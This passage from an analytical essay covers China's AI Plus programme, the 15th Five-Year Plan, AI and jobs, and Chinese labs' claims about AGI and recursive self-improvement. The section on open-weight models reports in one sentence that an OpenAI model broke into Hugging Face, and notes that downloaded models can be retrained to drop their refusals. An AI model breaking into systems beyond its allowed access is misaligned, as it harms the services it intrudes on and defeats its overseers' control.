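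The second step is productivity, which officials discuss under the name new quality productive forces (新质生产力), a phrase Xi introduced in 2023. In Marxist vocabulary, productive forces are the labour, tools and knowledge with which a society produces things. The "new quality" ones come from innovation instead of ever more workers and investment. Matt Sheehan, in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, explains the phrase as shorthand for using technology to raise total factor productivity in China's industrial economy. Economists often write output as

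Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

where K is capital, L is labour, α is the weight of capital, and A is total factor productivity, or how much the country gets out of a given amount of both. China's workforce is shrinking and its investments earn less than they used to, so more of its growth has to come from A.

There is some evidence that AI raises productivity, though much of what officials cite is promotional. 新华网's *实体经济和数字经济深度融合发展报告（2025）* (2025), a report on merging the digital and "real" economies, claims that AI has markedly raised efficiency and cut costs. The report grew out of a call for companies to submit their best applications, so it is evidence of what AI does for successful adopters but not for the average firm.

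The last step is common prosperity, the Party's stated aim of spreading wealth more evenly as the economy grows. In a 2021 speech that *Qiushi* published, Xi said this meant prosperity for everyone, not for a few, but he ruled out equal shares. He also warned against a "welfarism" that supports lazy people. Common prosperity therefore allows large differences in income and relies more on work than on benefits.

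This account leaves out demand, since higher productivity leads to higher output only if somebody buys the extra goods. Three days after the government published AI Plus, the NDRC held a press conference on the economy. SESEC (2025), a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports that the problems included weak household spending, fierce competition between companies and low returns on investment. If AI lets a factory make the same goods with fewer workers, and the displaced workers then spend less, household spending weakens further. China's planners therefore need to share the gains for growth as well as fairness.

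### What AI Plus sets out to do

The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) covers six fields:

- Science and technology, including large models for research and AI tools that turn discoveries into products faster.
- Industry, from product design and factory control to crop breeding, farm robots and finance.
- Consumption, meaning AI phones, connected cars, home robots and services such as digital companions.
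- People's livelihoods, which takes in work, personalised teaching, assisted diagnosis and care for the elderly.
- Governance, including city services, disaster warnings, policing and control of the internet.
- Global cooperation, through open-source AI, help for poorer countries and a governance system centred on the United Nations.

The programme targets a penetration rate (普及率) of 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030 for "applications such as new-generation smart terminals and agents" (新一代智能终端、智能体等应用), where "terminals" means devices. The State Council doesn't say what the rate is a percentage of. It could be people, households, companies or devices sold.

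Readers have interpreted the targets differently. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, takes the first to mean that more than 70 percent of people in China will use AI daily. 中国电子报 (2025), an electronics trade newspaper, applies it to connected cars, AI phones, smart homes and agents, and calls it an optimistic estimate. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* mistakenly describes it as 70 percent "deep integration" of AI with the six fields, which the State Council sets as a separate goal without a number. Sheehan asked several people, including Chinese experts in law or policy, and got several answers. He thinks the targets are nearly impossible to reach and can't be measured.

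If AI phones count, manufacturers can raise the figure by adding an assistant to every new model, even if no factory or clinic works better. A target for the share of hospitals that use AI in diagnosis, or for hours saved per worker, would be tied much more closely to living standards.

The State Council says that by 2035 China should have "fully entered" the stage of an intelligent economy and society, but it gives no figure for this goal. AI is supposed to support the older goal of "basically realizing socialist modernization" by the same year.

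Local officials have still tried to beat these targets. In December 2025, Chongqing's AI Plus action plan brought the 70 percent target forward to 2026 and set 80 percent for 2027, using almost the same undefined terms. In January 2026, the industry ministry and eight other agencies set more concrete targets for manufacturing, which can be counted. According to American Affairs, they want three to five general-purpose industrial models in use by 2027, along with a thousand industrial agents and five hundred demonstration projects.

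### What the 15th Five-Year Plan changed

In March 2026 China's legislature, the National People's Congress, approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. In DigiChina's forum on the plan, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan's text, up from six in the 2021 plan. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society wrote in the same forum that AI had gone from one priority among many to the "organizing logic" of a broad industrial transformation.

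The new plan makes AI Plus part of the country's main economic programme. The government is to buy and lease computing power, make it cheaper for small companies, and consider building very large computing clusters. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China attributes much of this to American export controls. Beijing can't quickly get more advanced chips, so it is trying to get more out of those it has by sending work to underused data centres and stopping local officials from building more of them without regard to demand.

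The plan is also more competitive in tone than AI Plus. American Affairs notes that AI Plus doesn't mention competition or the United States. Seven months later, the planners placed the same programme under an instruction to seize the "commanding heights" (制高点) of industrial AI applications. Their summary of AI Plus also drops consumption and global cooperation from the list of fields and adds culture, although they discuss consumer uses elsewhere in the chapter.

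The plan's twenty main indicators include neither the AI Plus adoption targets nor any measure of inequality. The closest indicator to those targets is the share of GDP from core digital industries, which should rise from 10.5 percent in 2024 to 12.5 percent in 2030. Two other indicators call for urban unemployment to stay below 5.5 percent and for disposable income to grow in step with GDP. The planners class both as expectations, while the targets for grain, energy, pollution and years of schooling are binding.

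The planners also want pay to rise in step with labour productivity. If pay per worker grows exactly as fast as output per worker, workers earn more but labour's share of national income stays the same. The plan does promise a better distribution of income and a larger middle-income group, but its list of main goals includes no figure for either.

### Is this abundance?

Abundance usually means that most goods become so cheap and plentiful that people no longer have to ration them or work to afford them. Some Western company heads promise something like this from superintelligence. The Chinese government's goal is much more modest. It wants GDP per person in 2035 to be twice its 2020 level, on a par with a moderately developed country. That takes growth of about 4.7 percent a year, slower than China has grown in most recent decades. This goal would be far too low if AI were about to multiply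 output, so officials seem to expect AI to keep a slowing economy growing at roughly its present pace.

The plan lists insufficient demand among China's main economic problems, describing supply as strong and consumption as weak. The country already makes more of some goods than it can sell at a profit. Kong and Li (2026) warn in *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”* that the AI sector may also be heading for overcapacity. A country can have abundant cars and solar panels without its people feeling rich if their wages are low or they save heavily for illness and old age.

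China's AI Plus programme borrows language from communist theory. The State Council promises a "revolutionary leap" in productive forces and profound changes in the relations of production. In Marxist theory, relations of production are the arrangements for owning the means of production and distributing what is produced. Marx expected that once productive forces had grown enough, society could give to each according to need. The programme has few passages on ownership. One encourages companies to give talented staff shares and stock options, as Silicon Valley companies do.

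Chinese businessmen have made bolder predictions. In 2016 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, said that the planned economy would grow in importance over the next thirty years because data would let people see the market's invisible hand. A year later Richard Liu, the founder of the online retailer JD.com, said that communism could arrive within his generation, because robots would do all the work and the state could distribute the wealth so that nobody was rich or poor. More recently, a DeepSeek researcher described the alternatives as communism or *Cyberpunk 2077*, a video game about a city ruled by corporations.

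Ma and Liu made different claims. Liu's is about plenty, but he doesn't explain why the owners of the robots would hand over what the robots produce. Feng Xiang, a law professor at Tsinghua University, addressed that problem in the *Washington Post* in 2018. He argued that AI in private hands would enrich a small group of owners, and that only public ownership could spread its benefits. He also thought AI might finally make a planned economy work.

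Ma's claim revives an old dispute about information. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that planners fail because much of the knowledge they need is held only by people on the spot, who reveal it through the prices they will pay or accept. Ma believed that data could supply this knowledge instead. The Peking University economist Zhang Weiying replied that entrepreneurs act on guesses about products and wants that don't exist yet, so no data can describe them. Zhang's argument seems right about new products but is weaker for routine decisions, such as how much rice to send to each shop, which retailers already leave largely to software.

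Beijing has sided with the critics, at least on paper. The five-year plan keeps the Party's formula that the market plays the decisive role in allocating resources. The plan's closest match to Ma's idea is the national computing network, in which public bodies monitor computing power across the country and direct work to spare capacity. This is central planning for one scarce resource, but companies can still buy computing power on the market.

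### Jobs, wages and insurance

AI Plus addresses distribution in one sentence of its passage on jobs. The State Council called for assessing employment risks, steering innovation towards fields that create many jobs, and softening AI's effects on employment. Sheehan had not seen an earlier Chinese document this high-ranking directly address unemployment caused by AI. He links the change partly to protests by Wuhan taxi drivers against Baidu's driverless taxis. He had also heard that the NDRC had commissioned a major study of the problem.

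Chinese scholars are cautious about how the gains will be shared. Li Lixing and Wang Anqi of Peking University reviewed the research in *人工智能技术进步如何影响不平等？* (2026) ("How does progress in AI affect inequality?"). In the models they discuss, a job is a bundle of tasks, and AI takes over some, makes people better at others and creates new ones. When AI takes over a task, income moves from the worker to whoever owns the system. But when it makes part of a job cheaper, people may spend more on the parts that still need a human, and wages there can rise. This is called the Baumol effect, after the economist William Baumol. Li and Wang conclude that the result depends on which tasks AI replaces, workers' skills, how firms reorganise, and the country's institutions. They want better data on actual adoption and more research on gig workers and young people in entry-level jobs.

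Official commentary is more optimistic. A 2026 commentary on Huanqiu, the Chinese-language site of *Global Times*, told worried graduates to look for opportunities. It cited market data showing 3.5 openings for every qualified AI technician and 5.2 for every robotics specialist. But those openings are little help to a call-centre worker replaced by a chatbot. The government recognises this mismatch between workers and vacancies, and the State Council's June 2026 plan for its employment-first strategy until 2030 names it as the main problem in the labour market. The plan treats avoiding large-scale unemployment as a minimum requirement and promises to get at least one person into work in every household where nobody has a job. Huang's *China unveils ‘employment-first’ plan that includes developing new AI-related jobs* reports that the plan also gives priority to stabilising employment in labour-intensive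 industries.

As Chinese workers retire, AI could do their work without putting anyone out of a job. In 2025 output per worker grew by 6.1 percent and the economy by 5 percent, so the number of people in work fell by about 1 percent. The five-year plan expects productivity to keep growing faster than GDP, which implies that employment will keep shrinking. But a record number of students graduated in 2026, and few of them want the jobs that retiring factory workers leave behind.

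The most detailed response came at the end of October 2026, when the General Office of the State Council published guidelines with 18 tasks. The labour ministry had promised a policy on AI and jobs in January, according to Xinhua's *China to unveil policy to address AI's impact on jobs* (2026). According to Rai's *What's inside China's 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses?* (2026), the guidelines encourage companies that introduce AI on a large scale to set up an "unemployment buffer period", during which they warn affected workers and help them retrain, change roles or find work elsewhere. Officials are to assess the risk to jobs before some large AI projects go ahead, watch how quickly labour-intensive industries adopt AI, and favour its use for dangerous work and for jobs that employers struggle to fill.

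The guidelines also include better social security for gig workers and changes to income distribution to suit the development of AI, according to Global Times' *China issues guidelines to boost AI-driven job creation, mitigate employment displacement risks* (2026). Rai adds that eligible people who lose their jobs should receive unemployment insurance. The eligibility condition matters because many migrants and delivery drivers have little or no cover.

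All this is much more than one sentence in fourteen months, and it shows that the leadership takes job losses seriously. But the buffer period is voluntary, and a company under pressure to cut costs has good reason to keep it short. The summary in *Global Times* mentions no budget, no level of benefits and no tax on the companies that gain most. The measures help workers find another job. They would do much less if AI reduced the total number of jobs or pushed wages down across the economy. Common prosperity would then require the large transfers that Xi discouraged when he warned about welfarism.

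The guidelines are also in tension with AI Plus, because the government is asking local officials both to spread AI as fast as possible and to be careful where it could replace many people. AI could save companies the most in wages in labour-intensive industries, so an official who protects jobs there gives up part of the productivity gain. Officials whose promotion depends on adoption figures will probably find it harder to justify caution than speed.

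### Will AI Plus work?

Shortly after the programme's release, Sheehan, a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, described such programmes as "call-and-response". Beijing sets a new priority, and local officials and investors rush to act on it in the hope of promotion or profit, as they did after the 2017 plan. Many of the projects are wasteful, but he thinks the method helped to spread internet services after 2015 and AI research after 2017.

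His bearish case starts with money. Local governments used to pay for such campaigns by selling land, and the housing slump has cut that income. Government revenue fell from about 25 percent of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19 percent in 2025. Private investment in Chinese AI companies also fell, from a peak of about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024, partly because years of erratic regulation had damaged investors' trust. Adopting AI is also harder. A restaurant could join a delivery app in an afternoon, but a factory that wants AI in its production line needs skilled engineers or a specialist supplier.

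In the optimistic case, the shortage of money matters less because Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and other rich cities can pay for experiments, and private firms can copy the ones that succeed. China's factories and hardware makers are close together, so robotics companies can test and improve their machines quickly. The programme also makes it politically safer for officials to try things that might fail. It may encourage courts to let AI companies train on copyrighted work, and it could speed up science if bureaucracy is what holds researchers back.

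Sheehan leaned towards the bearish case. He thought China might well spread AI quickly over five to ten years, perhaps faster than the United States, but he expected the cause to be an economic recovery, cheaper technology or stubborn entrepreneurs.

Funding has since turned out better than he feared. Triolo notes that a string of Chinese chip and model companies, among them Moore Threads, Zhipu and MiniMax, raised money on the stock market around the turn of 2026, and that large banks are rapidly increasing their loans to technology firms. According to American Affairs, Hangzhou pays up to 60 percent of what companies spend on computing power, which supports the point about rich cities. But much of this money goes to firms that build AI, and a textile mill in a poor province still has to pay for its own engineers.

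The adoption figures are harder to interpret. According to official data reported by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, over 30 percent of manufacturers with revenue of at least 20 million yuan (about $3 million) had adopted AI by the end of 2025. BelTA, the Belarusian state news agency, reports a Chinese claim that AI penetration in key industries exceeds 80 percent. Both could be true if the second figure includes any industry or company where anyone uses AI for anything. The first is more useful because it covers a defined group of companies, though it doesn't distinguish a chatbot in the sales office from a redesigned production line. It also dates from only four months after AI Plus, so most of those companies had probably started using AI before the policy.

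Other evidence is mixed. The law professor Angela Zhang writes in DigiChina's forum that driverless taxis operate in more than 20 Chinese cities, while American companies can run them commercially in only six. She credits the Chinese government's ability to change laws and approve trials quickly. Schaefer cites a state think tank's estimate that about 28 percent of Chinese users have moved to cloud computing, against roughly 60 percent in the United States. Low cloud use slows the spread of AI because many organisations have to run it on their own scattered and often inefficient servers. The evidence supports Sheehan's view that integration is the hard part, but it doesn't yet show how much AI Plus itself has achieved.

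### What the Chinese public thinks

Most Chinese survey respondents view AI favorably. In 2024 the polling company Ipsos asked adults under 75 in 32 countries whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. In China 83 percent agreed, compared with 39 percent in the United States. In a five-country poll that the public relations firm Edelman published in November 2025, 54 percent of Chinese respondents said they embraced the growing use of AI, compared with 17 percent of Americans.

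The gap is too large to be explained by wording, but these polls may overstate Chinese enthusiasm. Ipsos interviews people online and cautions that its Chinese respondents are more urban, educated and affluent than the general population. Such people use AI more and have less to fear from driverless taxis than a driver in Wuhan does. Neither question covered superintelligence or whether the government would share the gains fairly. Both polls predate the 2026 employment guidelines, so they can't show whether the public has since become as worried about jobs as officials have.

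### A public good for poorer countries

Chinese leaders also promise that AI will benefit other countries. AI Plus repeats Xi's phrase "international public good" and his offer to help the Global South. It adds plans for open-source technology and for cooperation on computing power, data and talent. Kong and Li describe similar commitments to share resources in the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which Beijing published in July 2025. Beijing's new international AI organisation is meant to serve the same purpose.

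Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be excluded. Open-weight models nearly fit this definition, because a university in Kenya can download one without taking anything from a user in Brazil, and the Chinese developer can't take the copy back. Computing power doesn't fit, because a chip serving one customer is unavailable to others and its owner can cut off access. Poorer countries mainly lack computing power, electricity and engineers, so free models do little to meet their greatest needs. The AI Plus passage on global cooperation offers no sum of money or quantity of chips.

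China also stands to gain from giving away AI models. Kong and Li conclude that Beijing now regards AI as an instrument of international influence as well as the backbone of its own development. A clinic that gets a useful diagnostic model for free benefits whatever the motive, but China's self-interest makes the offer less dependable, because the companies that release the models have to keep seeing a benefit in doing so. Chorzempa notes that the five-year plan doesn't prevent Alibaba or any other laboratory from closing its models.

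## What do Chinese AI companies say they are building?

China's planners judge AI mainly by how many factories, hospitals and households use it. The heads of several leading Chinese AI companies, however, say openly that they want to build AGI or superintelligence. They tend to say this in front of customers and investors, so what each company sells matters when interpreting these statements.

### Alibaba

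Alibaba runs an online marketplace and a large cloud computing business. On 24 September 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, devoted his keynote at the company's annual Apsara Conference in Hangzhou to artificial superintelligence. He said that achieving AGI "now appears to be a certainty", and that AI would then surpass humans and improve itself. ChinaTalk (2025) called this the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted superintelligence, in an industry that usually spoke of AI cautiously and as a tool.

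Wu described three stages of progress towards superintelligence, in which AI first acquires general intelligence, then acts autonomously and finally improves itself (TechNode, 2025). According to Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*, he wanted this because he expected AGI to free people from 80 percent of routine work and superintelligence to create "super scientists" and "super engineers". These benefits are much closer to the Western idea of abundance than anything in AI Plus.

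In November he repeated the three stages at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports that by then he thought the industry was entering the second stage, in which AGI was already a reality. In September he had defined AGI as human-level general cognitive ability and placed it in the future. AI had not advanced that far in six weeks, so he had probably loosened the definition to include existing AI agents.

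Wu's forecast suits Alibaba's business. He described large models as the next operating system and the cloud as the next computer, and Alibaba sells both. He also predicted that only five or six global cloud platforms would dominate, which gives customers a reason to choose a platform likely to be among them and investors a reason to fund it.

Judging by Wu's figures, the company seems more cautious than his rhetoric suggests. He said that the use of tokens, the fragments of text that models process and cloud companies charge for, was doubling every two to three months, a rate that would increase use at least sixteenfold in a year. But Alibaba Cloud was planning for its data centres to consume ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022, or about 26 percent growth a year. The company must therefore expect token growth to slow sharply, or chips and models to become far more efficient.

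*Alibaba Ramps Up AI Investment, Sees AGI as Starting Point* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports that Wu also promised to spend more on AI infrastructure than the 380 billion yuan (US$53 billion) over three years that Alibaba had already committed. Because the original commitment came before the speech, it is better evidence of confidence in the cloud market than of a new belief in superintelligence. Alibaba's shares rose sharply in Hong Kong that day, but investors may also have been responding to the extra spending and the cloud forecasts, so the rise doesn't show that they expect superintelligence.

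### DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng built DeepSeek with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. In July 2024, before the company was well known abroad, he told an offshoot of the Chinese business site 36Kr that DeepSeek would put research ahead of products and keep its models open. His more recent plans are known mostly from a leak.

In the spring of 2026 Liang held a four-hour online meeting with investors in DeepSeek's first outside fundraising. The round raised 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion), 40 percent of it from Liang himself, according to the business newsletter The Low Down. In late July a PDF presented as a transcript of the meeting began to circulate on the Chinese internet. The news site IT Home reported on it, TechNode (2026) relayed that report in English, and The Low Down published selected questions and answers. Bloomberg said in an article carried by Fortune (2026) that it had not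 verified the text.

The same article reported that DeepSeek had suspended its next fundraising round, partly because the online accounts of Liang's remarks had frustrated him. His reaction makes it more likely that the document is broadly genuine, though he might also have been frustrated if someone had distorted or invented the remarks.

In the leaked text, Liang calls AGI the "main quest". According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, this quest includes general-purpose intelligence, agents and chain-of-thought, in which a model works through a problem in written steps. Liang thinks learning is the most important unsolved problem. Companies train today's models on large sets of carefully prepared data, but he wants models that keep acquiring knowledge by themselves. He admitted that his team doesn't yet know how to achieve this. He considers world models, which simulate physical surroundings,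 irrelevant to higher intelligence, and expects AI that can improve itself to solve robotics later. Many Chinese scientists instead expect AGI to come through robots.

Liang puts research first partly for commercial reasons. A company that builds its products around today's models can lose everything when someone releases a much better one. He argues that making products for consumers and businesses will be trivial once AI is generally intelligent. He therefore told investors that DeepSeek was not competing for consumer traffic or trying to become the next ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In 2025 the company considered closing its consumer products but kept them because its users were so loyal.

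DeepSeek still needs income, which it gets from customers who pay to use its models on its own servers. Liang apparently told investors that business customers could, hypothetically, bring in hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026, and thought that enough growth could soon lead to a profit and a successful stock market listing. This ordinary business plan gives DeepSeek a reason to keep improving its models whether or not AGI is near.

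Liang's commitment to AGI is more credible than Wu's because he put about 20 billion yuan of his own money into the round and told investors that near-term revenue was not the priority, which many of them would not have wanted to hear. But the promise of AGI also helps to justify DeepSeek's valuation, which TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported as $45 billion before the investment.

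ChinaTalk reports that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four hours. Martin Chorzempa offers a possible explanation in an interview with Thompson (2026) in *How China Thinks About AI*. He says Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers and think they can piggyback on American work on security and alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. That plan works only if the Americans solve these problems in time and publish the solutions, and if the solutions also work for Chinese models.

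### Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot and Tencent

On 13 September 2026 Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, said it would spend about 60 percent of the net proceeds from its latest $5 billion fundraising on its next GLM models and its "fully self-training system", according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*. That comes to a little under $3 billion, but it also covers ordinary model development, so the share for self-training is unclear. "Self-training" could mean a model that generates and grades its own exercises, which is already common practice, or one that designs its successor. Still, investors can hold a company to its stated use of their money more easily than they can hold a chief executive to a speech.

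MiniMax claims to have taken a first step toward AI that improves itself. "Early Echoes of Self-Evolution", an article by its researchers, says the company's 2.7 model could update its memory and build complex skills while running reinforcement-learning experiments, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The model then fed the results back into its own learning. In March 2026 Luo Fuli, who leads the development of the electronics company Xiaomi's MiMo models, told the state-backed Zhongguancun Forum that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year. She said her field had begun to see an "actionable path" to it (Chow, 2026, *China races against US for AI's holy grail*).

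Chorzempa summarizes Moonshot's goal as "AGI and globalization", where globalization means winning customers abroad. He says other Chinese laboratories talk on earnings calls about trying to unleash recursive self-improvement. He thinks Chinese firms take AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most people believe, and calls himself an outlier for this view. Companies use earnings calls to impress shareholders, but they would have little reason to mention self-improvement if they thought their shareholders wanted only dependable office software.

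Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, has shown its interest by investing. In April 2026 The Information (2026) reported that Tencent and Alibaba were in talks to invest in DeepSeek, and a month later TMTPost listed both as prospective lead investors. Tencent may share Liang's aim, or it may want a financial return and access to good models. Alibaba was prepared to back a competitor to its own Qwen models, which suggests that it was hedging in case another company built the best model.

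### "The Last AI Built by Humans"

In September 2026, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutions published a paper called "The Last AI Built by Humans: Toward Genuine Recursive Self-Improvement". They count a change as genuine self-improvement only if it outlasts the task and passes to later systems, so a chatbot that corrects one of its answers doesn't qualify.

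The paper ranks AI systems by how much of the work of improving them humans have handed over to them. At Level 1, an AI carries out improvement procedures that engineers designed. For example, it might run a training recipe they wrote. At Level 2, it begins to choose how to upgrade itself. At Levels 3 and 4, it decides what new information or experience it needs, and adapts to changes after its release. At Level 5, it keeps refining the methods it uses to improve, so it would write better training recipes and also get better at writing them.

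They argue that automating parts of AI research could shorten development, reduce labour and computing costs, and give a company an advantage over its rivals. They expect progress to be easiest in software engineering and harder in robotics and scientific discovery, but give no timetable. They also want verified testing environments so developers can check that an update is safe and useful before deploying it.

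The paper is a classification and has not been peer-reviewed. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, said in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* that it offers no practical road map but could help developers and policymakers understand the risks. She also questioned the title, because a gradual handover may never produce an obvious "last" model built by humans. The paper acknowledges that self-improvement could need enormous computing power and continued human supervision, and that it would be pointless if the gains from each round did not justify the resources used.

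Existing experiments are modest. Earlier in 2026, an AI system called A-Evolve-Training tried different ways to train a 30-billion-parameter language model over four rounds, using the results of each round to plan the next. It slightly raised the model's test scores. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, told Live Science that it was "nonsense" to think AI would start producing ever better AI by itself, since it would also have to improve its hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. That seems too strong, because an AI might find much better training methods for existing chips, and the gains could be large before hardware became the limit. But Bentley is right that improving a model's score is much easier than doing the research that leads to a stronger successor.

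It is also hard to tell whether an AI has become better at improving itself. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies that described their systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 26 claimed that the improvement method itself had become better. To check this, researchers should apply the earlier and later methods to the same starting system with the same budget, and see which produces the better successor. Only four of the 26 did so. In the others, the final model may have been better simply because it had been through more rounds of an unchanged method.

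A higher score may also reflect faster searching rather than new abilities. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) demonstrates this with a simple program that repairs other programs and uses no neural network. When it used its failed attempts to rule out similar ones, the average number of checks it needed to find a repair fell from 1,094 to about 10, but it could solve exactly the same problems as before. It solved new ones only when Lu let it edit more of the code.

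*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) discusses a similar scale, which also ends at Level 5, and divides that level in two. A system is at "structural L5" if it changes its own method of improvement and later systems inherit and reuse the change. It is at "effective L5" only if independent tests on comparable budgets show that its successors are better. Investors in "self-evolving" models should ask which of the two a company means, because a company could truthfully say that its AI rewrites its own training methods even if the rewriting does not make later systems better.

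### Liu Shengyu and the case for open models

Chinese developers also make a moral argument about who should have access to advanced AI. One of the angriest statements of it came from Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek engineer who predicted that AI would soon match him at writing kernels, the low-level code that makes chips run models efficiently. On 13 September 2026, after DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, he wrote on his personal blog about living alongside AI with superhuman abilities.

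Liu described society's alternatives as communism or *Cyberpunk 2077*. Under communism, AI would greatly raise everyone's standard of living. He stopped there, joking that the censors might not approve anything further. In the *Cyberpunk* future, a few technology companies would control most resources, and a tiny minority would use the best AI to achieve something like "machine ascension", while everyone else would have only weak AI.

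He concluded that companies should supply frontier AI to everyone, openly and cheaply. He didn't trust OpenAI or Anthropic to do this, and wrote that letting Anthropic control the most advanced AI would be as serious as "letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies". He said he joined DeepSeek and stayed because it builds powerful AI and gives it away, which might make that outcome a little less likely.

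Liu's hostility to Anthropic is partly a response to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei thinks democracies should dominate AI because it could multiply national power, so he supports export controls against China. ChinaTalk condemned the comparison with Hitler but suggested that Liu probably saw it as a fair reply to Amodei's accusations against the Chinese system.

The post went viral. Huxiu, 36Kr and the state-owned Yicai covered it sympathetically, and most commenters on Zhihu and Xiaohongshu, two platforms popular with Chinese technologists, took Liu's side. Some praised DeepSeek's "inclusive vision", while others called Anthropic "techno-fascist" or dismissed Amodei's warnings as alarmism. DeepSeek did not endorse the post, but five days later it had not asked Liu to take it down. The commenters are a small, self-selected group, so their approval is better evidence of the mood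 in Chinese technology circles than of public opinion.

Liu's fear of concentrated power is reasonable. A company would find it harder to abuse its lead if anyone could download a model nearly as good. Cheap models also help people who can't afford American prices. Liang's version of the argument is more commercial. He predicts that China will become the world's token factory and push down the price of intelligence, as Chinese manufacturers have done with other goods.

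But the atomic bomb is a poor comparison for someone who wants everyone to have the technology. The Allies did not publish their bomb designs, and few people think they should have. If advanced AI is as dangerous as the bomb, the comparison supports strict control over who has it, which is close to Amodei's position. If AI is mostly useful and only moderately dangerous, Liu's case for sharing it is much stronger, but it is also less alarming if Anthropic builds it first.

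Liu keeps working on a technology that he expects to take over his craft. If he slowed down, he writes, other companies' models would end his career anyway, so he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". American developers give the same reason for not stopping. Open models do not remove this pressure and may increase it, because each release gives competitors something to build on.

### Market share, misuse and the temptation to close

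Giving models away can also be good business. At the Apsara Conference, Wu said he wanted Qwen to be the "Android of the AI era" (KrASIA, *Alibaba Cloud lays out vision for artificial superintelligence at Apsara Conference 2025*, 2025). Google lets manufacturers use its Android phone software for free and earns money from advertising and its app store. Alibaba can similarly attract developers with free models and sell them cloud computing. DeepSeek's open releases made it famous, and customers who first tried its models for free may later pay for the hosted version.

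The commercial motive weakens Liu's contrast between selfish Americans and generous Chinese, though it doesn't refute his argument about access. Companies that trail the leaders gain more from giving models away, since fewer customers would pay a high price for the second-best model. OpenAI and Anthropic might also give more away if they were behind.

Misuse is a more serious objection. People who download an open-weight model can retrain it to answer requests that its developer wanted it to refuse. The news digest AI Signal (2026) relays a warning from security experts that this now takes far less time and skill than before, and that developers can't see what users do with the altered models. It adds that people also use the same models for plenty of legitimate programming and image-making. Openness is plainly valuable for those uses, but when a model can help with cyberattacks or biological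 weapons, the harm from a single bad user could outweigh the benefit from many good ones. Closed models are not safe either, since OpenAI's own broke into Hugging Face, but a company can restrict a closed model or switch it off.

Liu's argument therefore works best for models that are useful but not very dangerous. It becomes harder to defend as models approach the "most frontier intelligence" that he wants everyone to have. He doesn't say whether DeepSeek should withhold a model that is very good at designing weapons.

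Chinese companies may also stop releasing their best models. At the conference where Wu promoted an open Qwen, Alibaba presented its largest model, Qwen3-Max, without releasing the weights. It could still truthfully call Qwen open because most of the smaller models were. Liang appears to assume that AGI will be open, and his large stake in DeepSeek gives him more power than most founders to keep it open. But DeepSeek now has outside investors who will want a return. If DeepSeek or any other Chinese company overtook the American laboratories, it could charge far more for exclusive access than it can now.

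### How far do founders speak for the state?

Liang seems unsure how close he wants to be to Beijing. He told investors that the government "won't give [them] a cent" if DeepSeek fails. Yet the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, the state-backed "Big Fund" for semiconductors, was due to be a lead investor in the same funding round. Liang also speaks of a "historic mission" to free China from its dependence on foreign hardware, which is similar to what Xi asked for in April 2025.

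Liang's remarks to investors about chips suggest that he shares the government's goal of self-reliance but won't let it hold up his research. Huawei allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, and Liang said he was buying them mainly to support the domestic industry. He said DeepSeek needed them less than its larger competitors did because it could "acquire some noncompliant chips".

Policymakers were also in the room when Luo gave her forecast about self-evolution, and the Chinese government helps to organise the Wuzhen conference where Wu repeated his three stages. Some researchers at the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory worked on the five-stage paper. Chinese officials therefore know that companies and researchers are pursuing superintelligence and self-improving AI, and allow them to discuss it in public.

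Beijing's tolerance of these companies' goals does not amount to endorsement, however. Matt Sheehan told Thompson that Americans interpret each new development as a step toward AGI, while China's political leaders are not settled on that view and see AI as a technology that can improve many industries. The founders' statements are therefore good evidence of what some Chinese laboratories are trying to build, but poor evidence of what Beijing wants. The government can support DeepSeek for the sake of cheap models and domestic chips without sharing Liang's belief in AGI.

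## What does the Western race framing claim?

In Washington, AGI has not been a subject for laboratories alone for some years. Fear that China might build it first helped to shape President Biden's chip controls, and President Trump's AI plan begins with the claim that the United States is in a race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the fullest version of the argument in June 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his long essay *Situational Awareness*. It has five steps:

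1. Superintelligence is near.
2. The first country to build it will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on every rival.
3. China is trying to build it, or soon will be.
4. A Chinese victory would be intolerable.
5. The United States must therefore stay ahead.

Few people in government defend all five. Trump's officials agree on the conclusion but disagree about whether superintelligence is coming soon.

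### Who makes each claim

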